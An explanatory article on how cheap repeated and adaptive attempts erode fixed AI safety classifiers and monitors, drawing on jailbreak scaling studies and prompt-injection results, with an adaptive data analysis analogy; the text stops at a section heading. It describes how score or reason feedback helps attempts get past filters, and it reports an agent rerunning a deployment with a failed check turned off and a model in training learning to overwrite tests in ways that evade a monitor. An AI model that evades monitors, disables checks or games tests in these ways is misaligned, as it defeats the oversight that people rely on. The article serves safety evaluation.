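# How cheap repeated attempts erode fixed AI safety classifiers and monitors

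## What a fixed safety filter is and what counts as a repeated attempt

Large language models are AI systems that answer written requests. Many now also work as agents, running commands, editing files or sending messages on a user's behalf. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training fails often enough that they add a safety classifier as a second check. This is a model that labels a request, an answer or an action as allowed or not, and so decides whether it goes through. Safety classifiers are also commonly called filters or guardrails, and one that watches what an AI system writes or does is a monitor.

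A classifier is fixed when its behaviour does not change from one attempt to the next, which is usually the case because nobody updates it between requests. A user can reword a blocked request in a few seconds, a script can do so thousands of times overnight, and an AI agent can try again after a monitor blocks its action. A classifier that stops nearly everything on the first attempt may therefore stop much less over repeated attempts. How much less depends on the number of attempts and what the submitter learns from each.

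### Where the check takes place

A request classifier checks each request before the model answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Google DeepMind built to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It is a probe, a very small model that takes as input the numbers that Gemini, the company's language model, has already computed while processing the request. It therefore costs almost nothing to run, whereas having a second language model about as capable as Gemini judge every request could double the cost of the service.

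Other classifiers check the answer. Anthropic used to pair a classifier for requests with a separate one for answers, until testers found answers that looked harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that judges the answer together with the request. It checks a batch of words at a time while the model is still writing, and if it flags the answer partway through, the system cuts the answer off.

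Filters for agents need to check actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier for the company's programming agent, Claude Code. It reviews riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run, in place of a human who would otherwise have to click "approve". *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which discusses monitoring agents in general, points out that a verdict that arrives after an action can prompt a response but is too late to prevent the action. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of review, from probes up to human staff, who are supposed to step in before an incident escalates.

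Many of these classifiers judge each sample alone, never several together. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) call such filters pointwise in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*. A pointwise classifier judges the thousandth variant of a request without taking the earlier ones into account.

### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Inside most classifiers there is a number. The classifier computes a score for how harmful the input seems, the developer picks a threshold, and any input that scores above it gets a flag, which is the decision that the submission is not allowed. The miss rate is the probability that one harmful attempt gets no flag. The false flag rate is the probability that a harmless submission does get one. In symbols, with y = 1 for a harmful input x and f(x) = 1 for a flag:

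miss rate = Pr( f(x) = 0 | y = 1 )

false flag rate = Pr( f(x) = 1 | y = 0 )

Raising the threshold means that the filter flags fewer harmless inputs but misses more harmful ones. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code illustrate this tradeoff, although there it comes from adding a second stage rather than moving a threshold. A fast first stage, instructed to err toward blocking, flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. After a slower second stage reconsidered the flagged actions, false flags fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

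A developer would accept such a trade because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false flag rate of 1% produces about 100 wrong flags for every harmful request. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this imbalance by choosing the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. The weight was 50 for a false flag on ordinary traffic, 5 for a miss, and 2 for a false flag on a harmless question that resembled an attack. Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats, and then measured what still got through.

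False flags are also hard to train away. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) reports that even large modern filters react to words like "bomb" in a question about history. In practice, a classifier with few enough false flags for ordinary users to tolerate will miss some harmful requests, and repeated attempts exploit those misses.

### Attempts and feedback

An attempt is one submission to the classifier, whether it repeats an earlier input or varies it. Blocked submissions count. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* separates an attempt from its effect because a rejected request changes nothing in the world but still belongs in the record of what the agent tried. The paper also describes a monitor that permanently rejects everything after the first forbidden request. This monitor is not fixed, because the same harmless request would pass before the violation and fail after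 it, so retrying against it gains nothing.

Whether an exact repeat counts as a new chance depends on which part of the system is random. The language-model judge in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) is deterministic, so the same input always gets the same verdict and only a variant is a new chance. Its miss rate therefore describes the mix of inputs, since the outcome for any single input is certain. If the classifier checks answers, however, repeating an unchanged request can help, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The same request can produce a different answer each time, and each answer is a new submission to the classifier.

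The feedback a submitter gets after each attempt varies in how much it reveals. The least informative kind shows only whether the attempt passed or was blocked. A score is more useful because it lets the submitter compare two failed attempts and continue from the one nearer the threshold. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) classify attackers by their level of access, distinguishing those who see only final outputs, those who also receive scores, and those with full access to the model's internals.

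Agents often get a reason as well. *Environment Steering* (2026) proposes a system that returns a rejected action with the rule it broke, advice specific to that rule, and the data the agent should use to build a corrected version. In most Claude Code sessions, by contrast, the agent learns only the name of the rule that its action matched, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation.

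Explaining a denial makes sense because many blocked agents are doing legitimate work. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of a rule-based filter for agents, one small model that received bare denials made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, about 1.9 tries each. With reasons, it made 1.4 tries per action. Across all the models in the study, the share of denied actions that agents went on to complete properly, for instance by first obtaining a missing confirmation, rose from 5.5% with bare denials to 9.1% with reasons. So reasons can reduce blind retrying. But they would be just as informative to someone trying to get a harmful action through, and these counts don't measure that effect.

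### Three kinds of submitter

A person makes few attempts, but those attempts may be good. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of test cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

An automated program relies on many attempts rather than insight. It submits variants, keeps the ones that came closest to passing the filter, and proposes more. It can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing.

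The third submitter is an AI model, whose repeated attempts can happen without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how Claude Code usually responds to a block by finding a safer approach or asking the user. But Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent reran it with the check turned off.

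An AI model can also face a monitor during training, where the number of attempts becomes very large. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, a method that makes responses more likely when they earn a high reward. In one of their tasks, which involved programming, the model could get the reward by overwriting the tests meant to grade its code. A monitor looked for this cheating, and the model received a penalty each time the monitor flagged it. Training ran for 400 steps with 256 responses per step, or roughly 100,000 attempts in a single run. Cheating earns more reward when it escapes the penalty, so training reinforces undetected cheating even if the model has no plan to evade the monitor.

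### More chances, or better ones

Suppose a hypothetical filter misses 1 harmful input in 1,000, and a submitter writes a fresh variant each time without using the filter's earlier responses. The attempts are independent, and each has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of success. The filter's miss rate stays constant, but the probability of at least one success rises to about 10% after 100 attempts and about 63% after 1,000. Ten successes take about 10,000 attempts on average.

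Now suppose the filter flags every harmful input except some in one unusual style. That style makes up 1 in 500 of the variants people write, and the filter misses half of those, so the overall miss rate is still 1 in 1,000. The first success still takes about 1,000 attempts. But a submitter who notices which input got through and keeps using that style then faces a miss rate of 1 in 2, so the next nine successes take about 18 attempts in total. If the filter also returns scores, and inputs in the unusual style tend to score a little lower, the first success may also take far fewer than 1,000 attempts.

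Attempts of this second kind are adaptive: the submitter chooses them based on earlier answers. The filter and its average miss rate stay the same, but the submitter moves toward inputs that the filter misses more often. Real retries will often fall between the two kinds. For example, an agent that rewords a blocked command and tries again makes only limited use of the filter's answer.

Wong and colleagues ran an experiment that nearly separates the two cases. Alongside real monitors, they simulated artificial ones that took the correct label for each response and randomly flipped it a set share of the time. These errors have no pattern, so no style of cheating escapes more often than another, and the model can't learn which style to use. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy limited cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. The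 real monitors' errors clustered on particular kinds of response, and the model moved toward those kinds during training. The experiment used one small model, and most of the comparison comes from one programming task. Still, the number of attempts alone can't easily explain the result, since the training runs were equally long.

### What a single measured miss rate leaves out

Developers commonly test a classifier by submitting each item on a fixed list of known attacks once and reporting the share that passes. That share is valid for the list when each attack is submitted once, but it doesn't describe independent retries, because two different filters can have the same score. For example, one filter might give each harmful request a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through on every attempt, while another always lets through the same one request in 1,000 and blocks the rest. Both score 0.1%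 on the test, but retrying eventually gets every request past the first filter and doesn't help against the second.

A miss rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is unreliable for adaptive attempts, because the submitter will try attacks that aren't on the list. Kramár and colleagues show that the reported miss rate can depend heavily on the list even when nobody adapts. They ran one probe with a fixed threshold on several collections of attacks. It missed 2.41% of attacks disguised by known methods, 8.58% of plain short ones, 26.25% of those spread over a conversation, and 42.46% of those that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

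Those rewritten attacks were single attempts made without feedback. In an earlier version of the collection, an attacking model learned whether each attempt had worked, but Kramár and colleagues found that this feedback did not produce significantly better attacks than the single rewrite. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee progress, but Nasr and colleagues, who put much more effort into their attacks, got past most of the 12 defences they tried more than 90% of the time, although most of those defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

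The way a tester counts attempts can even change which of two attacks looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks against three openly available models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of the attacks. They recommend giving every attack the same number of tries and reporting how failures accumulate. This would make the counts comparable, but would not by itself account for a submitter who learns from the filter's answers. A filter can withstand thousands of attempts that ignore its answers, then fail quickly once someone starts to use them.

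## Independent retries and how success grows with their number

The simpler case is a submitter who takes no notice of the filter's answers, so that earlier failures have no influence on the next attempt. Call p the probability that one such attempt succeeds. If getting past the filter is all it takes, p is the filter's miss rate; if the model behind the filter may also refuse, p is smaller. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two independent attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The submitter needs only one success, so:

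Pr(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, which leaves the 63% chance of at least one success mentioned earlier. This chance is below 100% even though a thousand attempts yield one success on average, because the average includes runs with two or more successes, which offset the 37% of runs with none.

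When p is small, the chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is very close to e^(−pN), so the chance of at least one success depends almost entirely on the product pN. That chance is about 10% when pN is 0.1, 63% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. If a developer makes p ten times smaller, the submitter needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance. This is a large obstacle for a person typing by hand but a much smaller one for a script. A cap on attempts helps only if it is small compared with 1/p.

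The formula also limits what a test with no successes can prove. If n independent attempts all fail, p could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. So 1,000 straight failures don't rule out a p of 0.3%, and at that p the next 1,000 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time.

### Why the average over many requests grows more slowly

Testers usually work through a list of harmful requests. They can measure the effect of repeated attempts with ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, which is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Fifty successes on one request therefore count the same as one success. ASR@1 is the ordinary success rate.

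If every request had the same p, ASR@N would follow the formula above, and the share of requests without a success would shrink exponentially, by the same factor with every 100 further attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) made up to 10,000 attempts per request on commercial models and found slower growth, with curves that roughly followed a power law. Under a power law, cutting the share without a success by a given factor requires multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed amount, such as ten, rather than adding a fixed number.

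To find where the power law comes from, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, replotted the data on 159 harmful requests separately for each request. Each one followed the exponential curve, as the formula requires, and for most models the power law appeared only in the average over requests. It appears there because requests differ in p, and those with a tiny p slow the rise of the average.

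Suppose a list has four equally large groups of requests, with p of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. ASR@N is then 19% at 10 attempts, 43% at 100, 68% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. Within each group, the share of requests that haven't yet succeeded falls exponentially, but groups with lower p take longer, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly one group's worth of successes. If every request had the list's average p of 2.8%, ASR@100 would be 94% rather than 43%.

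Schaeffer and colleagues also proved which mixtures of requests produce a power law. What counts is the density near zero, that is, how thickly requests cluster at very small values of p. Suppose that near p = 0 this density behaves like C·p^(a−1), with C and a both above zero. Then for large N:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C·Γ(a)·N^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The left-hand side is close to the remaining share once ASR@N is fairly high. Conversely, under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law with exponent a, the density must have this shape near zero.

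After N attempts, the requests without a success are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Integrating the density from 0 to 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−a), which is the power law. With a = 1, the density is flat near zero, and ten times as many attempts cut the remaining share tenfold. With a below 1, the density is concentrated near zero, and the same increase in attempts cuts the share by less than tenfold. Requests with a large p don't affect the exponent, because nearly all of them have succeeded long before N gets large.

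One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, didn't fit a power law because its ASR@N rose faster than any power law allows. Every request on the list succeeded within the budget, so there was no large group of very hard requests to slow the average's rise.

For a given average p, ASR@N is highest when all requests share the same p, and any variation between requests lowers it. If a paper reports only the average per-attempt success rate p, ASR@N can therefore lie anywhere between p and 1 − (1 − p)^N.

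### A model of the spread

Forecasting ASR@N requires a specific distribution for p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Near zero, its density is roughly proportional to p^(a−1), so it meets the condition for a power law with exponent a.

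Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives an exact expression for the remaining share:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(a+b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b+N) / Γ(a+b+N)]

For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−a), which leaves the scaling law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(a+b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average p of 0.4/4.4, or about 9%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69. At 1,000 attempts, N^(−0.4) is about 0.063, so the remaining share is about 0.107 and ASR@N is about 89%. The table compares this case with a list on which every request has p = 9%.

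| Attempts per request | ASR@N, Beta model with a = 0.4 and b = 4 | ASR@N, every request at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

The two lists look identical in a test with one attempt per request. Reaching 90% success takes 25 attempts per request on the uniform list and about 1,170 on the mixed one. Reaching 99% takes 49 on the uniform list and about 370,000 on the mixed one.

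The slowdown occurs because repeated failure is evidence that a request was hard from the start, even though its difficulty never changes. In the Beta model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j straight failures is a/(a + b + j). This chance starts at 9% and drops to 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The slowdown helps keep the hardest requests from being answered, but it offers little protection against a submitter who would accept any harmful answer, because that person can stick to the easy requests.

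When a is smaller, success grows more slowly at large N. Halving the remaining share takes 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is 5.7 times as many for a = 0.4 and 32 times as many for a = 0.2. Feng and colleagues write that a small a makes the risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies slower growth.

The practical use of the model is to predict expensive tests from cheap ones. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 159 requests, estimated a from the results, and extrapolated from the measured ASR@100:

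ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@100) × (100/N)^a

The Beta model's predictions for N = 1,000 differed from measured results by an average of 1.66 percentage points across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, where the judge is an automatic classifier that decides whether an answer was harmful. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, was off by 12.04 points on average. Its weakness is that it estimates p as zero for a request with no successes in 100 attempts, and so predicts that the request will never succeed. In one case, the true ASR@1,000 was 92.6%, while the simpler method predicted 77.2% and the Beta model 89.4%.

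These are good forecasts over a tenfold extrapolation, on two models. The fitted a and b are specific to the list of requests, attack, model and judge, so a developer who changes any of these has to fit a and b again. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran into the underlying difficulty, which is that a test with 100 attempts per request can't distinguish a p of 1 in 1,000 from a p of 1 in 100,000. They counted the requests whose p was too small for the test to resolve and chose a distribution that puts the right share of requests in that range. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error of the estimate roughly tenfold compared with fitting a line to the curve.

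Attacks differ in how p is spread over the requests, so their success curves can cross. In Feng and colleagues' tests against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another at a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the other. The same can happen with filters, so a filter that looks better than another in a single-attempt test can be worse after a few hundred retries.

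### What repeated attempts have achieved

The best-known figures come from work first posted in December 2024, in which Hughes and colleagues reached attack success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 attempts per request. Developers have replaced both models several times since, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. The result still matters because a crude attack that relied on random variation and repetition worked on the leading commercial models of the day.

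Training can change these numbers a great deal. Coalson and Hong (2026) observe in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* that a model's refusals often depend on a single internal signal. Their method removes that signal, retrains the model to refuse without it, and repeats the process until several independent mechanisms can each trigger a refusal. At 7,200 attempts per request, ASR@N fell from 98% to 14% on Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% on Gemma2-2B. Both are small, old models. All the percentages at 7,200 attempts are even numbers, which is consistent with a list of 50 requests. If the list was that size, 14% means seven requests, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

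Several older training methods did nearly as well in the same comparison, and on Gemma2-2B two of them did better, at 8% and 10%. The one that ended at 8% shows why the number of attempts matters, since its rate at 1,200 attempts was only 1.3%. The new method also reduced the share of harmless questions resembling harmful ones that Llama2-7B answered, from 72% to 46%.

For current commercial models, the best public evidence on how success rates change with the number of attempts concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document in the hope that an AI agent reading it will carry them out. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 110 browsing scenarios with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 10 of the 110 scenarios. The table compares this and some earlier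 results with what the formula would give if every case had the same p.

| Model, without added safeguards unless noted | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured ASR@N | If every case had the same p | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, built-in safeguards | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, built-in safeguards | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
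| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | practically 100% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5, browser | 6.04% | 10 | 16% | 46% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 2.09% | 10 | 6% | 19% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 9% | 23% | Anthropic |

The Opus 4.5 rows come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 row comes from that model's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat. The tests differ too much to compare the models. But the measured rate is below the uniform prediction in every row, and far below it in most, as a spread in p would produce.

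For Fable 5.1, part of the spread arises because some sessions switch to an older Claude model when they touch on sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. These sessions made up about 16% of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successes. Attempts that involved an older model succeeded roughly 12% of the time, compared with roughly 0.9% for the rest, so the overall average of 2.64% doesn't describe either group.

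Most other developers publish too little for this kind of comparison. A VentureBeat survey of safety documents from mid-2026 found that Anthropic reported injection results for several attempt counts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta showed no such breakdown. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol against injected instructions. If those were independent attempts, the ASR@100 could be anywhere from 3.77% to 98%.

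### Errors in judging success

Nearly all of these results rely on automatic judges, because nobody can read a million answers by hand, and the judges' mistakes accumulate just as successes do. If a judge wrongly labels 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, then 1,000 attempts produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even against a model that never gives a harmful answer.

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without changing the wording. None of these requests had succeeded in the single-attempt test. After 100 repeats, the success rate was 100% according to a check that only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier, and 50% according to a language model with detailed grading instructions. One of the researchers read the answers and put the rate at about 42%, by a standard they describe as informal.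 Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. More than half of the 100% figure was therefore an artefact of the grading, but the rise from zero to about 40% after plain repetition was probably real.

Better judges also give different results, though the differences are smaller. For the same attack on the same model, Feng and colleagues measured a success rate of 98% at 1,000 attempts with one judge and 88% with another.

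A judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times out of ten. Compared with a single verdict, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they switched off the judge's randomness, so it came from the judge and not from the attacks. However, their test set had only ten requests, and the stricter rule probably overcorrects. An answer that the judge labels harmful nine times out of ten would get ten harmful verdicts in a row only 35% of the time.

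Monteuuis and colleagues also point out that a prompt that has succeeded once may fail half the time when reused. This matters to someone who wants a reliable method, but less for the erosion of a filter, because the submitter may want only one harmful answer or destructive command.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula can hold even when attempts differ from each other and have different chances of getting through. If a program picks each variant at random by the same procedure, the attempts on a given request are independent, and p is the average chance of getting through over all the variants the procedure could produce. This describes most of the experiments above, at least approximately.

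Attempts are not independent in some ordinary situations. Repeating an exact input gives no new chance against a deterministic filter, so a submitter with 20 variants has only 20 chances, however often they resubmit them. Repeats do give new chances against a filter that is itself random. In Anthropic's browser test, the attacks came from earlier testing against Claude Opus 4.7, so ten attempts at a scenario may share the same weakness and fail together. This kind of dependence usually makes success grow more slowly than the formula predicts. Learning from the filter's answers makes it grow faster, and none of the curves in this section gives an upper limit on the success a submitter can reach that way.

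### How far the power law extends

Extending a fitted curve far beyond the data is risky. If one chooses the Beta model's a and b to match the Opus 4.5 results at 1 and 10 attempts, the model predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, while the measured value is 63%. Two data points are not much to fit a model to, and the attempts may not have been independent. But the mismatch could also arise if some scenarios had a moderate p and others had a p of practically zero, a split that a Beta distribution can't represent well.

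The curves that Coalson and Hong measured also flatten. On the original Gemma2-2B, ASR@N rose from 73.9% at 1,200 attempts to 81.9% at 4,800, and then only to 82.0% at 7,200. Perhaps the remaining requests never succeed, or perhaps the list just contained no requests with a p that made a first success likely between 4,800 and 7,200 attempts. A short list has too few hard requests to distinguish these explanations.

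Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that adding an injected prompt can change the growth in attack success from a slow power law to an exponential. This fits the theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues if the injection raises p for even the hardest requests, since there would then be no cluster of requests with p near zero to slow the average. A forecast based on a weak attack could therefore greatly underestimate the success of a stronger one.

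### Adding a separate classifier

Most of the long curves, including those from Hughes and colleagues and from Coalson and Hong, mainly describe models that refuse because of their own training. When a service adds a separate safety classifier, an attempt has to get past both the model and the classifier. If their errors are independent, the probabilities of getting past each one multiply. For example, if the model complies with 10% of attempts and the classifier misses 1% of them, then p = 0.001, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is again 63%.

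A classifier that misses 1% at random means the submitter needs about 100 times as many attempts. In the Beta example with a = 0.4 and b = 4, it would lower ASR@N at 1,000 attempts from 89% to about 40%, and the rate would return to 89% after 100,000. That is a substantial gain against a human attacker, but it would only slow down an automated one with free attempts and no risk of losing its account.

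Real classifiers don't miss at random, so the gain from retrying varies between requests. For example, a classifier might catch every variant of nine requests in ten and no variant of the tenth. If all requests are equally common, it misses 10% of attempts, but retrying never raises ASR@N above 10%. It could therefore be a better filter against repeated attempts than a classifier that misses only 1%.

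The few results that compare the same model with and without safeguards show very different gains. For Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that safeguards lowered ASR@200 from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a test of Claude Opus 4.5 in the Chrome browser, Anthropic found that an older set of safeguards reduced the success rate per attempt only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. In the September 2026 browser test, turning on probes and a classifier that reviews actions reduced the number of compromised scenarios from 10 to 0 for Fable 5.1 and from 18 to 1 for its predecessor, Fable 5.

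Zero successful attacks is an encouraging result, but it comes from 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Given that sample size, an attacker who makes ten attempts could still succeed in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios, and the test did not measure what would happen with a thousand attempts.

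## Adaptive data analysis and how many questions one sample can answer

A submitter who learns from a filter's answers is much like a statistician who asks many questions of one dataset and uses the early answers to choose later questions. The theory of adaptive data analysis describes how quickly the answers become unreliable. The dataset corresponds loosely to a fixed monitor and each question to an attempt, although the theory itself is about data, not safety filters.

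Data competitions show the problem in practice. The company Kaggle scores every entry on a fixed test set and publishes the scores, so competitors can adjust their models and resubmit. At the end, it scores the best entries on unused data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, point out that these final scores often reveal overfitting, meaning that the models had fit chance patterns in the reused test set and did worse on new data.

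### The setting

The theory starts with a population, P, and a sample, S, of n points drawn independently from it. An analyst wants to learn about the population but has no direct access to the sample, and instead sends questions to a program that holds it, called the mechanism. Each question is a statistical query, which asks what share of the population has some property. More generally, a query is a function q that gives every possible point a value between 0 and 1. The correct answer is the average of q over the population, q(P). The mechanism doesn't know the population, but it can compute the average over its sample:

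q(S) = [q(x₁) + q(x₂) + … + q(xₙ)] / n

The analyst asks k queries and may choose each one after seeing all the earlier answers. The mechanism succeeds if, with high probability, all k answers are within some margin α of their population values. Even an answer that matches the sample exactly is an error if it is more than α away from the population value.

Averages, correlations and the error rate of a classifier can all be expressed as statistical queries, and Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, observe that almost all natural machine-learning algorithms can be rewritten as a series of them. The guarantee has to hold for every possible analyst, including one who is trying to make the mechanism fail. This means that nobody has to predict how a particular analyst will behave, though the requirement may seem too strict for ordinary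 research.

### Queries fixed in advance

If the analyst writes down all the queries before seeing any answers, the mechanism can simply return the exact sample averages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values, limits the chance that any one of them is far off:

Pr( |q(S) − q(P)| > α ) ≤ 2·e^(−2α²n)

The chance that at least one of k answers is off by more than α is at most k times the bound for one query. Since that bound shrinks exponentially as n grows, k can grow exponentially with n too. With 10,000 points and a margin of 5 percentage points, the bound for one query is about 4 in 10²². The analyst could ask 10¹⁹ queries, and the chance of one or more bad answers would still be below 1%.

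The inequality holds only if q is independent of the sample. Earlier answers contain information about the sample, so a query that depends on them also depends on the sample, and the inequality no longer applies.

### How exact answers mislead

Two queries can be enough to cause a large error. Suppose a population has 100 equally common types of people, numbered 1 to 100, and the sample is three people, of types 2, 5 and 7. The analyst's first query gives type 1 the value 0.1, type 2 the value 0.01, type 3 the value 0.001, and so on. The mechanism returns the exact sample average, 0.0033367. The analyst multiplies this by three and gets 0.0100101, which has ones in the second, fifth and seventh decimal places, so the sample must contain types 2, 5 and 7. The analyst then asks what share of people are of type 2, 5 or 7. The sample average is 100%, but the true share is 3%.

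*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) calls this a decoding attack. It depends on very precise answers, so a mechanism can block it by rounding. It also uses a query that no ordinary analyst would ask. But overfitting also happens with rounded answers and natural queries if the analyst asks more queries.

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives an example in which an analyst wants to predict a yes-or-no label from many yes-or-no features. The label is a coin flip unrelated to the features, so no rule can be right more than 50% of the time on the population. The analyst asks how often each feature matches the label, keeps the features that score above 50%, and builds a classifier that takes a majority vote among them. The analyst then uses the last query to ask how accurate this classifier is.

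With 10,000 points and 1,000 features, about 500 features match the label more than half the time by luck, averaging about 50.4% of the sample. These small advantages add up when the features vote, because they all favor the correct label. The classifier's true accuracy is 50%, but a normal approximation puts its accuracy on the sample at about 57%, or about 71% with 10,000 features. Smith gives somewhat lower figures, 55% and 67%.

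Only the last query in this example was adaptive, since the analyst could have written down all the others in advance. In general, the error of exact averages grows like √(log k / n) for queries fixed in advance and like √(k/n) for adaptive ones. The error for adaptive queries therefore reaches any fixed margin once k is roughly proportional to n. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) expresses this as the sample size required for a margin α, which is about log(k)/α² points for fixed queries and about k/α² for adaptive ones.

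One fix is to split the sample into k parts and answer each query from a new part. This restores the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires, but each answer then uses only n/k points, so the sample can still support no more than about n queries.

### What noise adds

Dwork and colleagues found that a mechanism can do much better by adding Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about k^(1/4)/√n, to each sample average. The largest error over k adaptive queries is then also about k^(1/4)/√n, which stays small until k is close to n².

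In a larger version of the voting example, with a million points and a million features, exact answers would again lead to a reported accuracy of about 71%. The suggested noise is about 3 percentage points, while the features' scores typically differ from 50% by only about 0.05 points, so an analyst who keeps the features with noisy scores above 50% is choosing almost at random. The resulting classifier is right on about 50.4% of the sample, and the mechanism reports that figure give or take about 3 points. The noise makes each answer less precise but removes nearly all of the 21-point error.

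The number of rounds also matters. A round is a batch of queries that depend on answers from earlier batches but not on each other, so the voting example has two rounds however many features there are. The misleading result disappears if the analyst asks about the features using half of the sample and tests the classifier on the other half. Dwork and colleagues give a method that works for r rounds even if nobody marks where each round ends. It answers from one part of the sample until a separate set of points reveals overfitting, then moves to a fresh part.

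| How the analyst asks and the mechanism answers | Error over k queries, up to constants | Queries that n points support at a fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance, exact averages | √(log k / n) | exponentially many in n |
| Adaptive, rounded sample averages | √(k/n) | about n |
| Adaptive, a fresh part of the sample each time | √(k·log k / n) | slightly fewer than n |
| Adaptive, Gaussian noise | k^(1/4)/√n | about n² |
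| Adaptive in r rounds, a fresh part only after overfitting | √(r·log k / n) | exponentially many in n/r |

The best method therefore depends on the analysis. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared several methods on test analyses. Splitting the data gave the lowest error for an analysis with 400 preliminary queries and one final query that depended on them. Gaussian noise reduced the error for an analysis in which each of 400 queries depended on the previous ones. They also built a tool that reads the code of an analysis and computes an upper limit on the number of rounds in the analysis.

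### Why privacy prevents overfitting

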